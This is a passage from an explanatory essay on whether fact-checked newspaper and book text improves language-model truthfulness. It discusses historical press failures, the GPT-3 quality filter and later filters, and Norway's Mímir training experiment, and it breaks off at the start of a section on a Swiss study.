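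This is one participant's recollection, but it resembles the exchange of access for silence in Besley and Prat's model. Having many newspapers didn't help, because all their correspondents depended on the same censors. Jones had left the country and no longer needed the censors' permission. An editor comparing the reports would have seen several resident experts contradict one visitor, without knowing that the experts all had the same reason to deny the story.

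*The New York Times* printed a letter from Jones on 13 May, six weeks after Duranty's article. Spartacus Educational's *1932-33 Soviet Famine* recounts that Jones stood by his report and said censorship had turned the correspondents into "masters of euphemism and understatement", who wrote "food shortage" when they meant famine. The newspaper did not publicly acknowledge Duranty's failures until the 1980s, about fifty years after the article.

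In 2003 the New York Times asked the historian Mark von Hagen to review the articles that had won Walter Duranty a Pulitzer Prize. Von Hagen found that Duranty often wrote in the "enthusiastically propagandistic language of his sources" and recommended withdrawing the award, according to the Mail & Guardian's *NY Times's Pulitzer Prize 'should be taken away'* (2003). The Pulitzer Prize Board's *Statement on Walter Duranty* agreed that the articles fell "seriously short" of modern standards. But the board let the prize stand because it saw no clear and convincing evidence that he had set out to deceive. That decision concerned only his honesty in the 13 winning articles, which he wrote in 1931, before the famine. Neither the award nor the decision to keep it is evidence that his 1933 reporting was accurate.

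### Iraqi weapons

Before the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, its government said that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. American newspapers repeated these claims prominently, but searches after the invasion found no such weapons. In May 2004, editors at The New York Times reviewed their own coverage in *The Times and Iraq*. Many of the flawed articles had relied partly on Iraqi exiles who wanted Saddam overthrown. American officials who favoured war had often confirmed the exiles' stories, and some later admitted that the exiles had misled them too.

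The exiles' stories came from very few people. *Chalabi in Charge*, a radio report by On the Media, describes a letter that the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, sent to a US Senate committee in June 2002. The letter listed 108 news reports that cited information from the group's defectors, of whom there were only six. The stories appeared in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, *Vanity Fair* and *The Times* of London, among others, and news agencies circulated them further. CIA and FBI officers had interviewed several of the defectors and dismissed them as unreliable, exaggerating or coached. A reporter who looked for confirmation in another newspaper could easily find the same defector's story again.

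According to the editors' note, part of the problem was that editors who should have challenged reporters were "perhaps too intent on rushing scoops into the paper". Daniel Okrent, who represented readers as public editor of The New York Times, went further four days later. In *Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2004), he called the failure "not individual, but institutional" and criticised editors who defend a doubtful claim by saying that they are only reporting what a source said.

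By that standard, an editor is responsible for whether a source is quoted accurately, but not for whether the source's claim is true. A front-page article in December 2001 opened by accurately reporting that a defector "said he personally worked on renovations" of secret weapons sites, one of them under a Baghdad hospital. American officials took him back to Iraq in 2004 to point out the sites, and found no evidence of weapons work there. The newspaper reported this in May 2004, 29 months after the original article.

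*The Washington Post* had similar problems. For *The Post on WMDs*, its media reporter, Kurtz (2004), interviewed more than a dozen colleagues and counted more than 140 front-page stories between August 2002 and the invasion that focused heavily on the government's case against Iraq. Articles questioning that case usually ran well inside the newspaper. The executive editor, Leonard Downie, said this was partly because sceptical officials wouldn't give their names, although Kurtz points out that the newspaper frequently quoted unnamed people. Editors also worried more about doubting a true claim than about repeating a false one, because journalists who expressed doubts risked looking silly if the weapons turned up, according to Bob Woodward, a senior editor.

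Reporters at Knight Ridder, a newspaper chain, did better by relying less on top officials and talking to lower-ranking people in the intelligence services, the military and the diplomatic corps. These sources told them that the evidence was thin. Larger news organisations rarely followed up these stories, according to the American Journalism Review.

In Besley and Prat's capture model, competition between outlets prevents suppression, but it encouraged the Iraq errors. An outlet gained attention by being first with a defector's story, and nobody could quickly prove the story wrong. Besley and Prat acknowledge that they assume news can be verified, and they cite other models in which bias comes from readers or reporters and more outlets can make it worse.

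### Stories that never ran

A survey of published stories can't detect this kind of suppression. The sources who check newspaper stories for researchers do report missing details, but they can't check a story that never appeared. A survey would have found no errors about Teapot Dome in the Albany newspaper during the two weeks it ignored the scandal. A survey would also have missed the decision by an editor at *The Washington Post* in October 2002 to kill "Doubts", an article about senior Pentagon officials who thought the government was underestimating the risks of an invasion.

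Delay and placement can have much the same effect. *The New York Times* held an article about pressure on CIA analysts for a week and printed it three days after the Iraq war began. In September 2002, its lead story reported the government's claim that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for making nuclear fuel. The first hints that the tubes might be unsuitable came 1,700 words into the 3,600-word article.

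To find omissions, researchers need a list of facts from outside the text they are checking. Gentzkow and colleagues made one for each scandal and checked which facts each newspaper had printed. Counting only the errors in the Republican newspapers' Teapot Dome stories could have made those newspapers look as reliable as the ones that covered the scandal properly.

Omissions can also change what a language model learns. Suppose 60 passages in its training text give the true answer to a question and 40 give a false one. If editors suppress 25 of the true passages, the false answer becomes more common, 40 passages to 35.

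### The corrected record

Newspapers also exposed all these failures. The New York Sun broke the Crédit Mobilier story, and an American newspaper published Jones's account of the famine before Duranty attacked it. The Nation's *The Postwar Post* reports that in August 2003 *The Washington Post* ran a 5,663-word front-page investigation into how the government had exaggerated the evidence on Iraq's nuclear programme. Discover's *The Long Shadow* quotes Bill Keller, who ran *The New York Times* when it published the editors' note, as later arguing that the remedy for bad journalism is "more and better journalism".

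This is a strong reply, because where a government controls every outlet, no rival newspaper can publish the correction. Corrections also change what a model is trained on. American newspapers up to the present contain the claims about Iraqi weapons and many later articles explaining that they were wrong. The later articles may well outnumber the original claims by now, since the failure became famous.

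Less famous falsehoods may never get that much attention. Corrections also tend to be less prominent than the stories they correct. *The New York Times* printed its editors' note on page A10. The note said that an earlier article challenging the aluminium tubes claim, which had also run on A10, might have belonged on the front page. In March 2004, two months before the note, Keller still saw no reason to recant, according to The American Prospect's *Media Bad Year*. Okrent complained that the newspaper had never revisited some of its exclusives, even after they were discredited. Historians can study these three episodes because somebody eventually exposed them, so the episodes can't show how often editors pass on a shared falsehood that nobody corrects.

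## What the GPT-3 quality filter selected

Text that editors have checked can improve a language model only if developers select it for training. Most developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that includes newspaper articles, advertisements, forum threads and error messages. The archive has no labels showing which pages an editor checked, so OpenAI used a quality classifier to choose pages for GPT-3.

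*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of compressed text from 2016 to 2019 down to 570 gigabytes, or 1.3 per cent. The pages that passed the filter supplied 60 per cent of GPT-3's training text. The rest came from books, Wikipedia and other collections that OpenAI added whole.

### How the classifier scored a page

The method has five steps:

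1. Collect examples of good text. Brown and colleagues used Wikipedia, books from the web, and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes.
2. Collect examples for comparison. These were unfiltered Common Crawl pages, good and bad alike.
3. Turn each page into word counts. A formula assigns every word to one of a fixed number of slots, and the program counts the words in each slot, ignoring their order.
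4. Fit a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for telling two groups apart. It gives a slot a positive weight if its words are more common in the good examples and a negative weight if they are more common in the random pages.
5. Score new pages. The program adds up the weights of a page's words, plus a constant, to get a total *z*. The score is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which always lies between 0 and 1.

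The program never checks claims against facts. Whether a high score indicates accuracy depends on which pages were used as good examples and how closely accurate pages resemble them.

Only some of the good examples were edited text. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examined OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of WebText. The most common sources in OpenWebText were the BBC, *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, which each supplied between 1.1 and 1.5 per cent of the documents, but it also had many pages from blogging platforms such as Tumblr. OpenAI didn't identify the books it used, but in Books3, a similar public collection, the most common authors wrote romances, mysteries and children's books, which a publisher may edit heavily without checking facts.

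### Which pages the filter kept

OpenAI didn't simply keep every page above a certain score. For each page, the program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which small numbers are common and large ones rare, and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus the page's score. With OpenAI's setting of 9, a page with score *s* had this chance of surviving:

chance of being kept = (2 − *s*)⁻⁹

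| Score | Chance of being kept |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.2% |

Brown and colleagues wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also a few that looked unlike their examples. Lowering the filter's setting keeps more pages. *The Pile* (2021), which describes a public training collection built with a similar filter, reports that a setting of 1 kept 59 per cent of pages and a setting of 9 kept 6 per cent.

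A small example shows how a false article can outscore a true one. Suppose the constant is −1 and the classifier has learned these weights, which are invented for the example:

- "according" +1.2, "reported" +1.0, "Tuesday" +0.8, "statement" +0.5
- "lol" −0.8, "nope" −0.5, "I" −0.4, "my" −0.3
- every other word 0

The false article reads, "Doctors reported on Tuesday that coughing can stop a heart attack, according to a statement." The true forum post reads, "I asked my doctor and nope, coughing can't stop a heart attack lol."

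| | False news article | True forum post |
|---|---|---|
| Total *z* | −1 + 1.0 + 0.8 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | −1 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.8 = −3.0 |
| Score | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Chance of being kept | 52% | 0.2% |

The false article is about 200 times as likely to end up in the training text. Changing "can" to "can't" would make it true, but its score would still be 0.92. A real classifier would probably give "can't" a negative weight, because contractions are more common in casual writing. The correction would then lower the article's score.

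### Reliable and unreliable news outlets

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether the filter could distinguish reliable from unreliable news. OpenAI hadn't released its classifier, so they built a replica from the published description, using Wikipedia, Books3 and OpenWebText as good examples. The replica distinguished these sources from random web pages with 92 per cent accuracy on text not used to train it.

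They then used the filter to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rates high for factual reliability, and 7,700 from outlets it rates low. They found no statistically significant difference in scores (*p* = 0.085). If the filter treated both groups alike, chance would produce a difference at least this large 8.5 per cent of the time, and researchers usually require a figure below 5 per cent.

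A test can also fail to detect a difference because the sample is too small, but this sample was large. Gururangan and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which works out what share of each group falls below every possible score and finds the largest gap, *D*, between the two shares. For groups of *n* and *m* articles, the approximate relation is:

*p* ≈ 2e^(−2*D*²*nm*/(*n* + *m*))

Putting in 9,900, 7,700 and 0.085 gives a *D* of about 0.019. If the test used all the articles, the shares of reliable and unreliable articles that passed would have differed by no more than about 2 percentage points at any cut-off score.

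Some of the articles from unreliable outlets scored very high. One, which scored 0.93, claimed that the German government was starving unvaccinated people by pushing grocers to ban them. Another, which scored 0.98, opened with official figures on American births in 2020, then referred to the "so-called" pandemic and accused the global elite of wanting to reduce the population. If OpenAI's own classifier had given the same scores, its rule would have had a 54 per cent chance of keeping the first article and an 84 per cent chance of keeping the second.

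The test is less sensitive because the ratings apply to outlets, not articles, and unreliable outlets also publish accurate articles, such as football results. If, for example, 25 per cent of articles from low-rated outlets and 5 per cent from high-rated ones contain a serious falsehood, a filter that rejected every false article and passed every accurate one would produce a gap of 20 percentage points, ten times the gap observed. But a filter that rejected false articles only 10 percentage points more often than accurate ones would produce a gap of 2 points, which could be too small for the test to detect reliably. The result therefore rules out that the filter detects falsehoods well, but the filter could still detect them very weakly.

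The comparison also covers only news. The filter might still make training text more accurate on average by removing scams and chain messages, if those contain more falsehoods than the news it keeps. Gururangan and colleagues didn't train language models on filtered and unfiltered text, so their study can't show whether the filter made GPT-3 more truthful.

### Subject, length and style

Gururangan and colleagues also scored articles from American high school newspapers, drawn from a collection of 910,000. These generally scored lower than professional news, so the filter picked up differences between amateur and professional writing.

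They used 10,000 opinion pieces from the school newspapers to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant.

| Feature of the opinion piece | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| About Trump and the presidential election instead of food | +35 |
| About sport instead of food | +25 |
| Twice as long | +9 |
| Uses words such as "I" or "you" | −5 |

Together, the features in the analysis explained about a third of the variation in scores. Subject had a much larger effect than pronouns. The effect of subject may work against truthfulness in one respect, because a filter that gives political writing high scores selects more text on the subject that parties and governments have most reason to distort.

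Gururangan and colleagues also used the filter to score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for people who speak another first language. The scores varied widely with the essay question and correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12). Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while those on whether it is best to travel in a group with a guide averaged 0.05, perhaps because the travel question invites personal stories.

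The filter tended to score Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays lower than amateur fan fiction. It gave higher scores to school newspapers from larger schools in richer, more urban and better educated areas, although each of these factors had a small effect. For example, a doubling of local house prices was associated with a score one percentage point higher.

### When the filter is too strict

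In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) used a filter like GPT-3's to make six 40-gigabyte training sets, each filtered more strictly than the last, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks, including reading comprehension and science questions, rose at first and then fell. If a high score were a good measure of quality, keeping only the highest-scoring pages should have produced the best model.

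Gao's explanation is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. A mildly strict filter removes obvious rubbish, but a very strict one keeps pages that superficially resemble the good examples and discards useful text that looks different.

To check this, Gao trained more classifiers to recognise text resembling books and abstracts of medical papers. The share of book-like pages stayed fairly steady until the filter was discarding about 60 per cent of documents, then fell sharply. Pages resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier. Peer reviewers check most medical papers, so the strict filter was discarding text that looked like some of the most carefully checked writing available. This happened because Gao's examples of good text were pages popular on Reddit. OpenAI's examples also included books and Wikipedia, which may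 have reduced the problem, but its filter was stricter than any that Gao tried.

### Educational pages and helpful answers

Developers have changed what they count as good text since GPT-3's filter was made in 2020. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes two popular approaches, each used for a public collection of web pages. FineWeb-Edu uses a classifier that scores educational value. DCLM uses one that learned to distinguish ordinary web pages from the kind of sample instructions and answers that developers use in post-training.

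In FineWeb-Edu's method, a large language model grades a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A much smaller model learns to predict those grades and scores the remaining pages, because running the large model on the whole web would cost too much. Developers typically keep pages that score at least 3.

DCLM's examples of good text come from a Reddit forum where users explain things in simple terms and from OpenHermes, a set of AI-generated instructions and answers. Editors check neither source before publication. A high DCLM score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful answer, regardless of who wrote it or whether anyone checked it.

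The classifiers also give high scores to exam questions. The developers of Gaperon, a family of English and French language models, mixed questions from AI benchmarks into a large set of documents and scored everything. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that the DCLM classifier placed every sample from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, in the top 5 per cent. A model trained on DCLM's selection may do well on such tests partly because it has seen many similar questions, so its scores are weak evidence of whether it repeats misconceptions.

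These filters score a page by its text alone. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) cites a study that compared pages' DCLM scores with the number of other pages linking to them. The correlation was about −0.11, so if anything, heavily linked pages scored slightly lower. Links are only a rough sign of reputation, but the result suggests that the DCLM filter doesn't favour well-known sources.

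Some criteria mention facts without requiring them to be true. *FIRE* (2025), a method for combining several quality ratings, has an AI grader judge whether a page has "many facts and trivia", with a preference for specific and obscure ones. The chain message about coughing would score quite well because it tells readers exactly how often to cough.

### Removing bad pages

Developers usually explain quality filters by saying that they find web pages resembling a small set of excellent text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is misleading. An ideal classifier's score depends on a ratio:

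score = *p*(good) / (*p*(good) + *p*(web))

Here *p*(good) is how common a type of page is in the good examples, and *p*(web) is how common it is on the ordinary web. If recipes make up 2 per cent of the good examples and 1 per cent of the web, they score 0.67. If chemistry notes make up 0.1 per cent of the good examples and 0.01 per cent of the web, they score 0.91, even though recipes are 20 times as common as chemistry notes in the good examples. A page's score therefore depends on how rare its type is on the ordinary web as well as how common it is in the good examples.

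Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on text selected by filters that varied in strictness and in the set of good examples they used. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' answers to school science questions. But with most sets of good examples, it eventually made the models worse at predicting those examples. If the filter had worked by selecting text like the good examples, the models should have become better at predicting them.

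Nait Saada and colleagues also used a filter to build a set of good examples large enough to train a model on. That model answered 50.1 per cent of the science questions correctly. They used the same set as the good examples for a second filter, and a model trained on the web pages this filter selected got 53.8 per cent. They conclude that filtering is about "removing the 'bad', not only imitating the 'good'". The bad pages in a web archive include garbled, badly formatted and uninformative ones. Removing these can help a model learn even if the remaining pages are no more accurate, because falsehoods that are well written don't have these faults and are left in.

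The scores also don't seem to measure quality in general. When Nait Saada and colleagues shuffled the words on some pages, models trained on cleaner text usually predicted the shuffled text better than models trained on it. They found no such pattern when they ranked pages by the filter's scores, and suggest that the scores mostly reflect similarity of style or subject. Their tests covered general knowledge and reasoning, but not truthfulness about popular misconceptions.

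### Rewriting a page in Wikipedia's style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, separated style from content more directly. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia articles, with instructions to change only the presentation. Then they scored both versions of each page with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two other educational-value classifiers.

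| Classifier | Average rise in score | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 0.43 | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 0.41 | 1.18 | 1.59 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.30 | 1.19 | 1.49 |

Depending on the classifier, 5 to 7 per cent of the pages failed the usual cut-off of 3 before the rewrite but passed it afterwards. With FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the average score rose in all 26 subject areas tested.

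Part of the increase may be deserved, because a clearly organised page is easier to learn from. The rewriting model may also have added or dropped information despite its instructions. But if a false claim remains after the rewrite, its page is now more likely to enter the training text. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that someone could use this weakness to get propaganda past a filter.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz traced part of the problem to the large model whose grades the classifiers learn to predict. Human raters scored 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's instructions, and their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than a large model's. The gap may be smaller for typical pages, because the researchers had chosen pages on which rewriting made a big difference.

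### Filters that grade factual accuracy

Some recent filters do take accuracy into account. The Gaperon developers trained their own classifier on grades that covered accuracy along with clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness, so a page could make up for weak accuracy with good writing.

In *Learning from the Best, Differently*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) had one of OpenAI's GPT models grade pages separately on 11 qualities, including factual accuracy. The accuracy grade ran from 0 for a page full of errors to 3 for one with no detectable errors. They told the model to ignore unfamiliar facts and look only for obvious errors. A page about an obscure event could therefore get full marks because the model had no information about it. A popular misconception could also pass if the model had learned it as fact.

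Accuracy was only one of the 11 grades used to decide which pages to keep. He and colleagues combined the grades into a few composite scores and trained small models to predict those scores from a page's text. The models couldn't look anything up, so they could score a new page only by features they had learned to associate with good grades.

He and colleagues then trained 1.5-billion-parameter language models on different selections of text. Choosing pages with the highest average of four composite scores gave 58.6 per cent accuracy across five benchmarks, worse than choosing pages at random (63.2 per cent). He and colleagues think the top pages were too similar to one another. Choosing the best pages on each composite score separately gave 66.0 per cent. The benchmarks tested science knowledge, common sense and physical reasoning, but not truthfulness. The researchers also didn't run a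 version without the accuracy grade, so the gain can't be attributed to more accurate text.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of accuracy, though in finetuning rather than pretraining. The researchers removed incorrect claims from documents, finetuned models on the remaining claims, and measured how often the models made things up. According to the subtitle, "models' internal beliefs can improve factuality". But checking individual claims is much harder across the trillions of words in a pretraining collection than in a small set of documents.

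Developers could also judge the source instead of the text. *CrediBench* (2025) describes methods for predicting the credibility of whole websites. Language models that rated websites from their own knowledge were off by about 15 per cent of the scale on average and by more than 70 per cent in the worst case. They also declined to rate between 20 and 40 per cent of the websites, usually because they knew too little about them. When they could search the web, they declined only about 5 per cent. Links between websites also helped predict credibility. Because a credibility rating covers a whole website, it can't separate a newspaper's accurate stories from its false ones. But it lets a developer choose text by publisher instead of by style, as researchers in Norway and Switzerland did when they added publishers' text to a model's training data or removed it.

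## Adding newspapers and books: the Norwegian experiment

In November 2023 an organisation of Norwegian rights holders demanded that the government compensate them for the use of their work in training AI. The government asked the National Library of Norway to find out how much such work improves a language model. In the Mímir project, the library and two universities trained models with and without the copyrighted part of the library's large digital collection of Norwegian books and newspapers.

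The project bears on the third step of the argument, whether a model trained on edited text repeats fewer falsehoods. But the researchers set out to measure quality in general, and they had only six months to collect the text, train the models and write many of the tests. They finished the first version of their report in July 2024. The National Library of Norway published it in Norwegian in August, as *Mímir-prosjektet* (2024), and released a revised English version, *The Mímir Project* (2024), in October.

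### How the models differed

The researchers put together two collections of text. The base corpus has 40 billion words, including web pages and Wikipedia. The extended corpus has 82 billion and adds the copyrighted newspapers and books. They then made 17 models, each with 7 billion parameters:

1. They trained two models from scratch, one on each corpus. Each model went through 64,000 training steps of about 2.5 million words, or 160 billion words in all.
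2. They gave the same training to two copies of Mistral 7B, an existing model that had learned mostly from English text.
3. They made nine copies of the base model from step 1 and trained each for another 10,000 steps on a different selection of copyrighted text, such as newspapers alone.
4. They trained the four models from steps 1 and 2 on 5,000 sample instructions and answers, which produced four more models.

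In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues tested the models on 28 tasks, grouped into nine skills such as translation, reading comprehension and world knowledge. They compared the average scores with those of the base model from step 1.

| Text added | Words in the selection | Average gain over the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the extended corpus | 42 billion | 6.73% |
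| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 billion | 6.52% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 billion | 6.37% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 billion | 5.51% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 billion | 3.22% |
| Fiction books | 5.3 billion | −1.40% |

A gain of 6.73 per cent would raise a score of 50 to about 53.4. Most of the improvement came from newspapers, which helped about twice as much as nonfiction books. Using both raised the gain by only 0.15 percentage points over newspapers alone.

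Part of the newspapers' advantage may come from the choice of tests. In one task the models summarised news articles, and in another they wrote headlines for stories from the newspaper *VG*. Some of the passages in a reading test also came from the news. Training on 9 billion words of newspapers gives a model practice at these tasks, whether or not the newspapers were accurate.

### Edited fiction and edited nonfiction

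Fiction was the only selection for which the researchers reported a loss in average score. Yet publishers edit novels as well as newspapers and textbooks, sometimes more heavily. If editing by itself made text better for training, fiction should have raised the score. The National Library of Norway concludes that non-fictional content accounts for much of the benefit of copyrighted text.

The model trained on fiction wrote the most varied text but did worst on grammar and punctuation. The researchers called this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian novelist. Punctuation that an editor accepts in a novel can count as a mistake in a grammar test, so training on well-edited fiction may still lower a model's score.

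The comparison has two weaknesses. Because the fiction selection was small, the model went through it more than five times in 10,000 training steps, while another model went through the newspapers only about twice. Some of the drop in performance may therefore come from repetition. The tests also favoured factual and routine work, because the researchers had no good way to measure creative writing in Norwegian.

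Fiction also can't be used to test the effect of fact-checking, because editors don't check whether the events in a novel happened. The result counts against the idea that any text from a publisher improves a model. It doesn't establish whether newspapers helped because editors had checked them or because they describe the real world. To find out, researchers would need to train another copy of the base model on the same amount of unedited factual writing, such as blogs and forum answers on the same subjects. If that model gained as much as the newspaper model, editing would not explain the improvement.

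Mímir had no such model. The researchers divided text by copyright, which only roughly matches whether an editor checked it. The base corpus included Wikipedia, for example, and the National Library of Norway's Norwegian-language report describes the corpus as only "mainly" free of copyrighted content. If the base corpus already contained some edited journalism, the experiment would underestimate the effect of adding more.

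The library's AI laboratory, NbAiLab, has since released a preview of Borealis 2, a family of models pretrained on licensed material. A text can be licensed without anyone having checked it. Even if all the licensed text were edited, measuring its effect would require a second, otherwise identical model trained without it.

### Other differences between the models

The extended model had more varied text as well as more edited text. Both models from step 1 trained on 160 billion words, so the number of times each read its corpus was:

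- base: 160 ÷ 40 = 4 times
- extended: 160 ÷ 82 = about 2 times

Three quarters of the base model's training was therefore on repeated text, compared with about half for the extended model. Another 42 billion words of ordinary web pages might also have helped.

Copyrighted books and newspapers from Norwegian publishers account for only 26 billion of the 42 billion extra words. Much of the remaining 16 billion or so is probably foreign-language text, since the breakdown by de la Rosa and colleagues shows more of it in the extended corpus. That text could have improved translation between Norwegian and English, one of the nine skills, without any contribution from Norwegian editors.

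The nine models from step 3 had a different advantage over the base model, having trained for 74,000 steps instead of 64,000. Nobody trained the base model for another 10,000 steps on its own corpus, so the 6.37 per cent gain combines the effects of the newspapers and of 16 per cent more training. Extra training didn't guarantee a better score, since the fiction model had just as much and scored no better than the base model. It is fairer to compare the newspaper and nonfiction models with each other than with the base model, because both had the same number of extra steps.

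The scoring method adds some uncertainty. For most tasks, the researchers wrote four to six versions of the prompt and kept each model's best result. They also varied the number of worked examples in the prompt where a task allowed it. Suppose one model scores 50 with all five versions of a prompt, and another scores 40, 44, 47, 51 and 54. The second model ranks higher, although its average is only 47.2. Best-prompt scoring favors models whose answers depend heavily on the wording. A user who doesn't know the best prompt will not get that score.

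### The truthfulness score

One of the nine skills, "fairness and truthfulness", combined three tests, according to the description of NbAiLab's *mimir-evaluation-suite*. One tested for social bias by checking which of two sentences a model assigned a higher probability. The other two came from NorTruthfulQA, a Norwegian version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions.

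*A Collection of Question Answering Datasets for Norwegian* (Mikhailov, Mæhlum and colleagues, 2025) describes how NorTruthfulQA was made. Students who were native speakers translated questions from the English benchmark, adapted them to Norway where necessary and wrote new ones. The dataset has 545 multiple-choice questions and 471 that a model answers in its own words. For example, "it grows longer" counts as a false answer to the question of what happens to your nose if you tell a lie.

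These questions come close to testing the claim about edited text, but de la Rosa and colleagues give each model only a combined score for fairness and truthfulness. A model could therefore score higher by becoming less biased without becoming more truthful, and a rise in bias could cancel out a gain in truthfulness. In the library's ranking of the four models from steps 1 and 2, the extended model trained from scratch came second on the combined skill and the base model trained from scratch came joint third. Newspapers and books may have made the extended model more truthful, but this ranking is also compatible with their having no effect on truthfulness.

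A separate score would still have been imprecise. NorTruthfulQA has 488 multiple-choice questions in Bokmål, the more common of the two written forms of Norwegian. For a model that gets about half of them right, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 488), or 2.3 percentage points, and the 95 per cent margin is about 4.4 points either way. If adding newspapers raised the score from 50 to 53.4, the researchers would need to compare the two models' answers question by question to tell whether the difference was real.

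Some summaries of the project overstate these results. *Mímir*, from Sigma2, the Norwegian organisation that supplied computing power, presents the gains as particularly large where factual accuracy matters. *Mímir project and training on copyright-protected material*, from Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian health directorate, more cautiously describes the project as a study of linguistic quality.

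### When the average rises and truthfulness falls

Other Norwegian models show that average scores and truthfulness can move in opposite directions, so a higher average doesn't necessarily mean a model is more truthful. NbAiLab now advises against using the Mímir tests and recommends an improved set, NorEval, which scores truthfulness separately. *NorEval* (2025) gives results for 19 models from various developers, but not for the Mímir models. In four cases, the results include both an existing model and a version trained further for Norwegian or other Scandinavian languages.

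| Original model | Version with further training | Overall score | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | NorMistral-7B-warm | 39.7 → 43.6 | 46.0 → 31.6 |
| Mistral-7B | NorwAI-Mistral-7B | 39.7 → 45.5 | 46.0 → 36.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | NorMistral-11B | 47.6 → 54.4 | 29.7 → 23.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | AI-Sweden/Llama-3-8B | 47.0 → 51.3 | 34.0 → 31.4 |

In all four cases, the overall score rose and the truthfulness score fell. NorMistral-11B had the highest overall score of the 14 pretrained models and the best score for knowledge of Norway and the world, but the lowest for truthfulness. Across the 14 models, the correlation between overall and truthfulness scores is about −0.5. Fourteen models are too few to establish a general trade-off, especially as several are closely related.

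These models learned from different mixtures of text, so the figures don't isolate the effect of edited text. A model with better Norwegian may also have learned more Norwegian misconceptions, just as larger models in 2021 repeated more English ones. Whatever the cause, an average gain of 6.37 per cent from adding newspapers isn't good evidence that newspapers made the model more truthful.

### Starting from an existing model

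The benefit of published text shrank when training started from Mistral 7B instead of from scratch. The extended model trained from scratch ranked above its base counterpart on all nine skills. The extended model that started from Mistral 7B ranked higher than its base counterpart on four skills, tied on two, and ranked lower on three, including world knowledge, where newspapers and nonfiction might have been expected to help most.

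The National Library of Norway describes the difference between the two Mistral-based models as very small and says it still needs to test whether chance could explain the difference. Mistral 7B's developer hasn't disclosed what text it used, so the model may already have learned from much edited text. If so, further newspapers and books would add less. They may also add less for companies that train on much larger collections than Mímir's.

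The library's report appears to contradict itself on which of these two models did better on fairness and truthfulness. The extended model comes first in the text, but in the ranking table the base model is first and the extended model is joint last of the four. The text follows the average scores given by de la Rosa and colleagues, while the table combines the models' ranks on each measure.

Both can be right if, for example, the base model scores 51, 51 and 40 on three measures and the extended model scores 50 on each. The base model ranks first because it scores higher on two of the three, but the extended model has the higher average, 50 compared with 47.3. The real scores may have followed a different pattern, but a disagreement like this means neither model was clearly better across the individual measures. It gives no reason to think that adding newspapers and books to an existing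 model makes it more truthful.

The same conflict occurs for Norwegian grammar, punctuation and idioms, where the Mistral-based base model is one of the strongest according to the text but third in the table. Anyone citing a single Mímir result should therefore check whether it comes from the averages or the ranks.

### After training on instructions

Training on sample instructions improved all four models by similar amounts. The National Library of Norway takes this to show that the main advantage comes from the pretraining text and that instructions add a steady improvement. Equal gains leave the gap between two models unchanged in points but reduce it in percentage terms. If two models score 50 and 53.4, the second is 6.8 per cent better, and if both then gain 10 points, its lead falls to 5.7 per cent.

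This is some evidence for the fourth step of the argument, that a general gain from pretraining can survive post-training. But the post-training was very light. It used 5,000 examples and no reinforcement learning, which could have penalised false answers.

Other developers' post-training changed truthfulness much more, and it lowered scores more often than it raised them. *NorEval* includes five pretrained models and their instruction-trained versions. Mistral-Nemo-12B's truthfulness score rose from 29.7 to 42.7 and Llama-3-8B's from 34.0 to 39.5. But Mistral-7B's fell from 46.0 to 31.9, NorMistral-7B-warm's from 31.6 to 24.7, and that of AI Sweden's version of Llama-3-8B from 31.4 to 12.3. A small gain from edited pretraining text could easily disappear under changes of 5 to 19 points in either direction.

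## Removing news publishers: the Swiss experiment

Another way to test the value of edited text is to remove it from the training data. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zürich, tests whether a model gets worse when its developer leaves out websites that refuse to supply training text. Many of those websites belong to newspapers, and the researchers removed 1,158 news publishers from one model's training data.

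A website can refuse crawlers (programs that collect web pages) through a file called robots.txt, which lists the ones that may visit. Common Crawl follows the version of the file in place when it visits, so if a newspaper began refusing crawlers in 2024, pages collected in 2019 are still in the archive. Fan and colleagues removed these older pages as well.

### Three versions of one corpus

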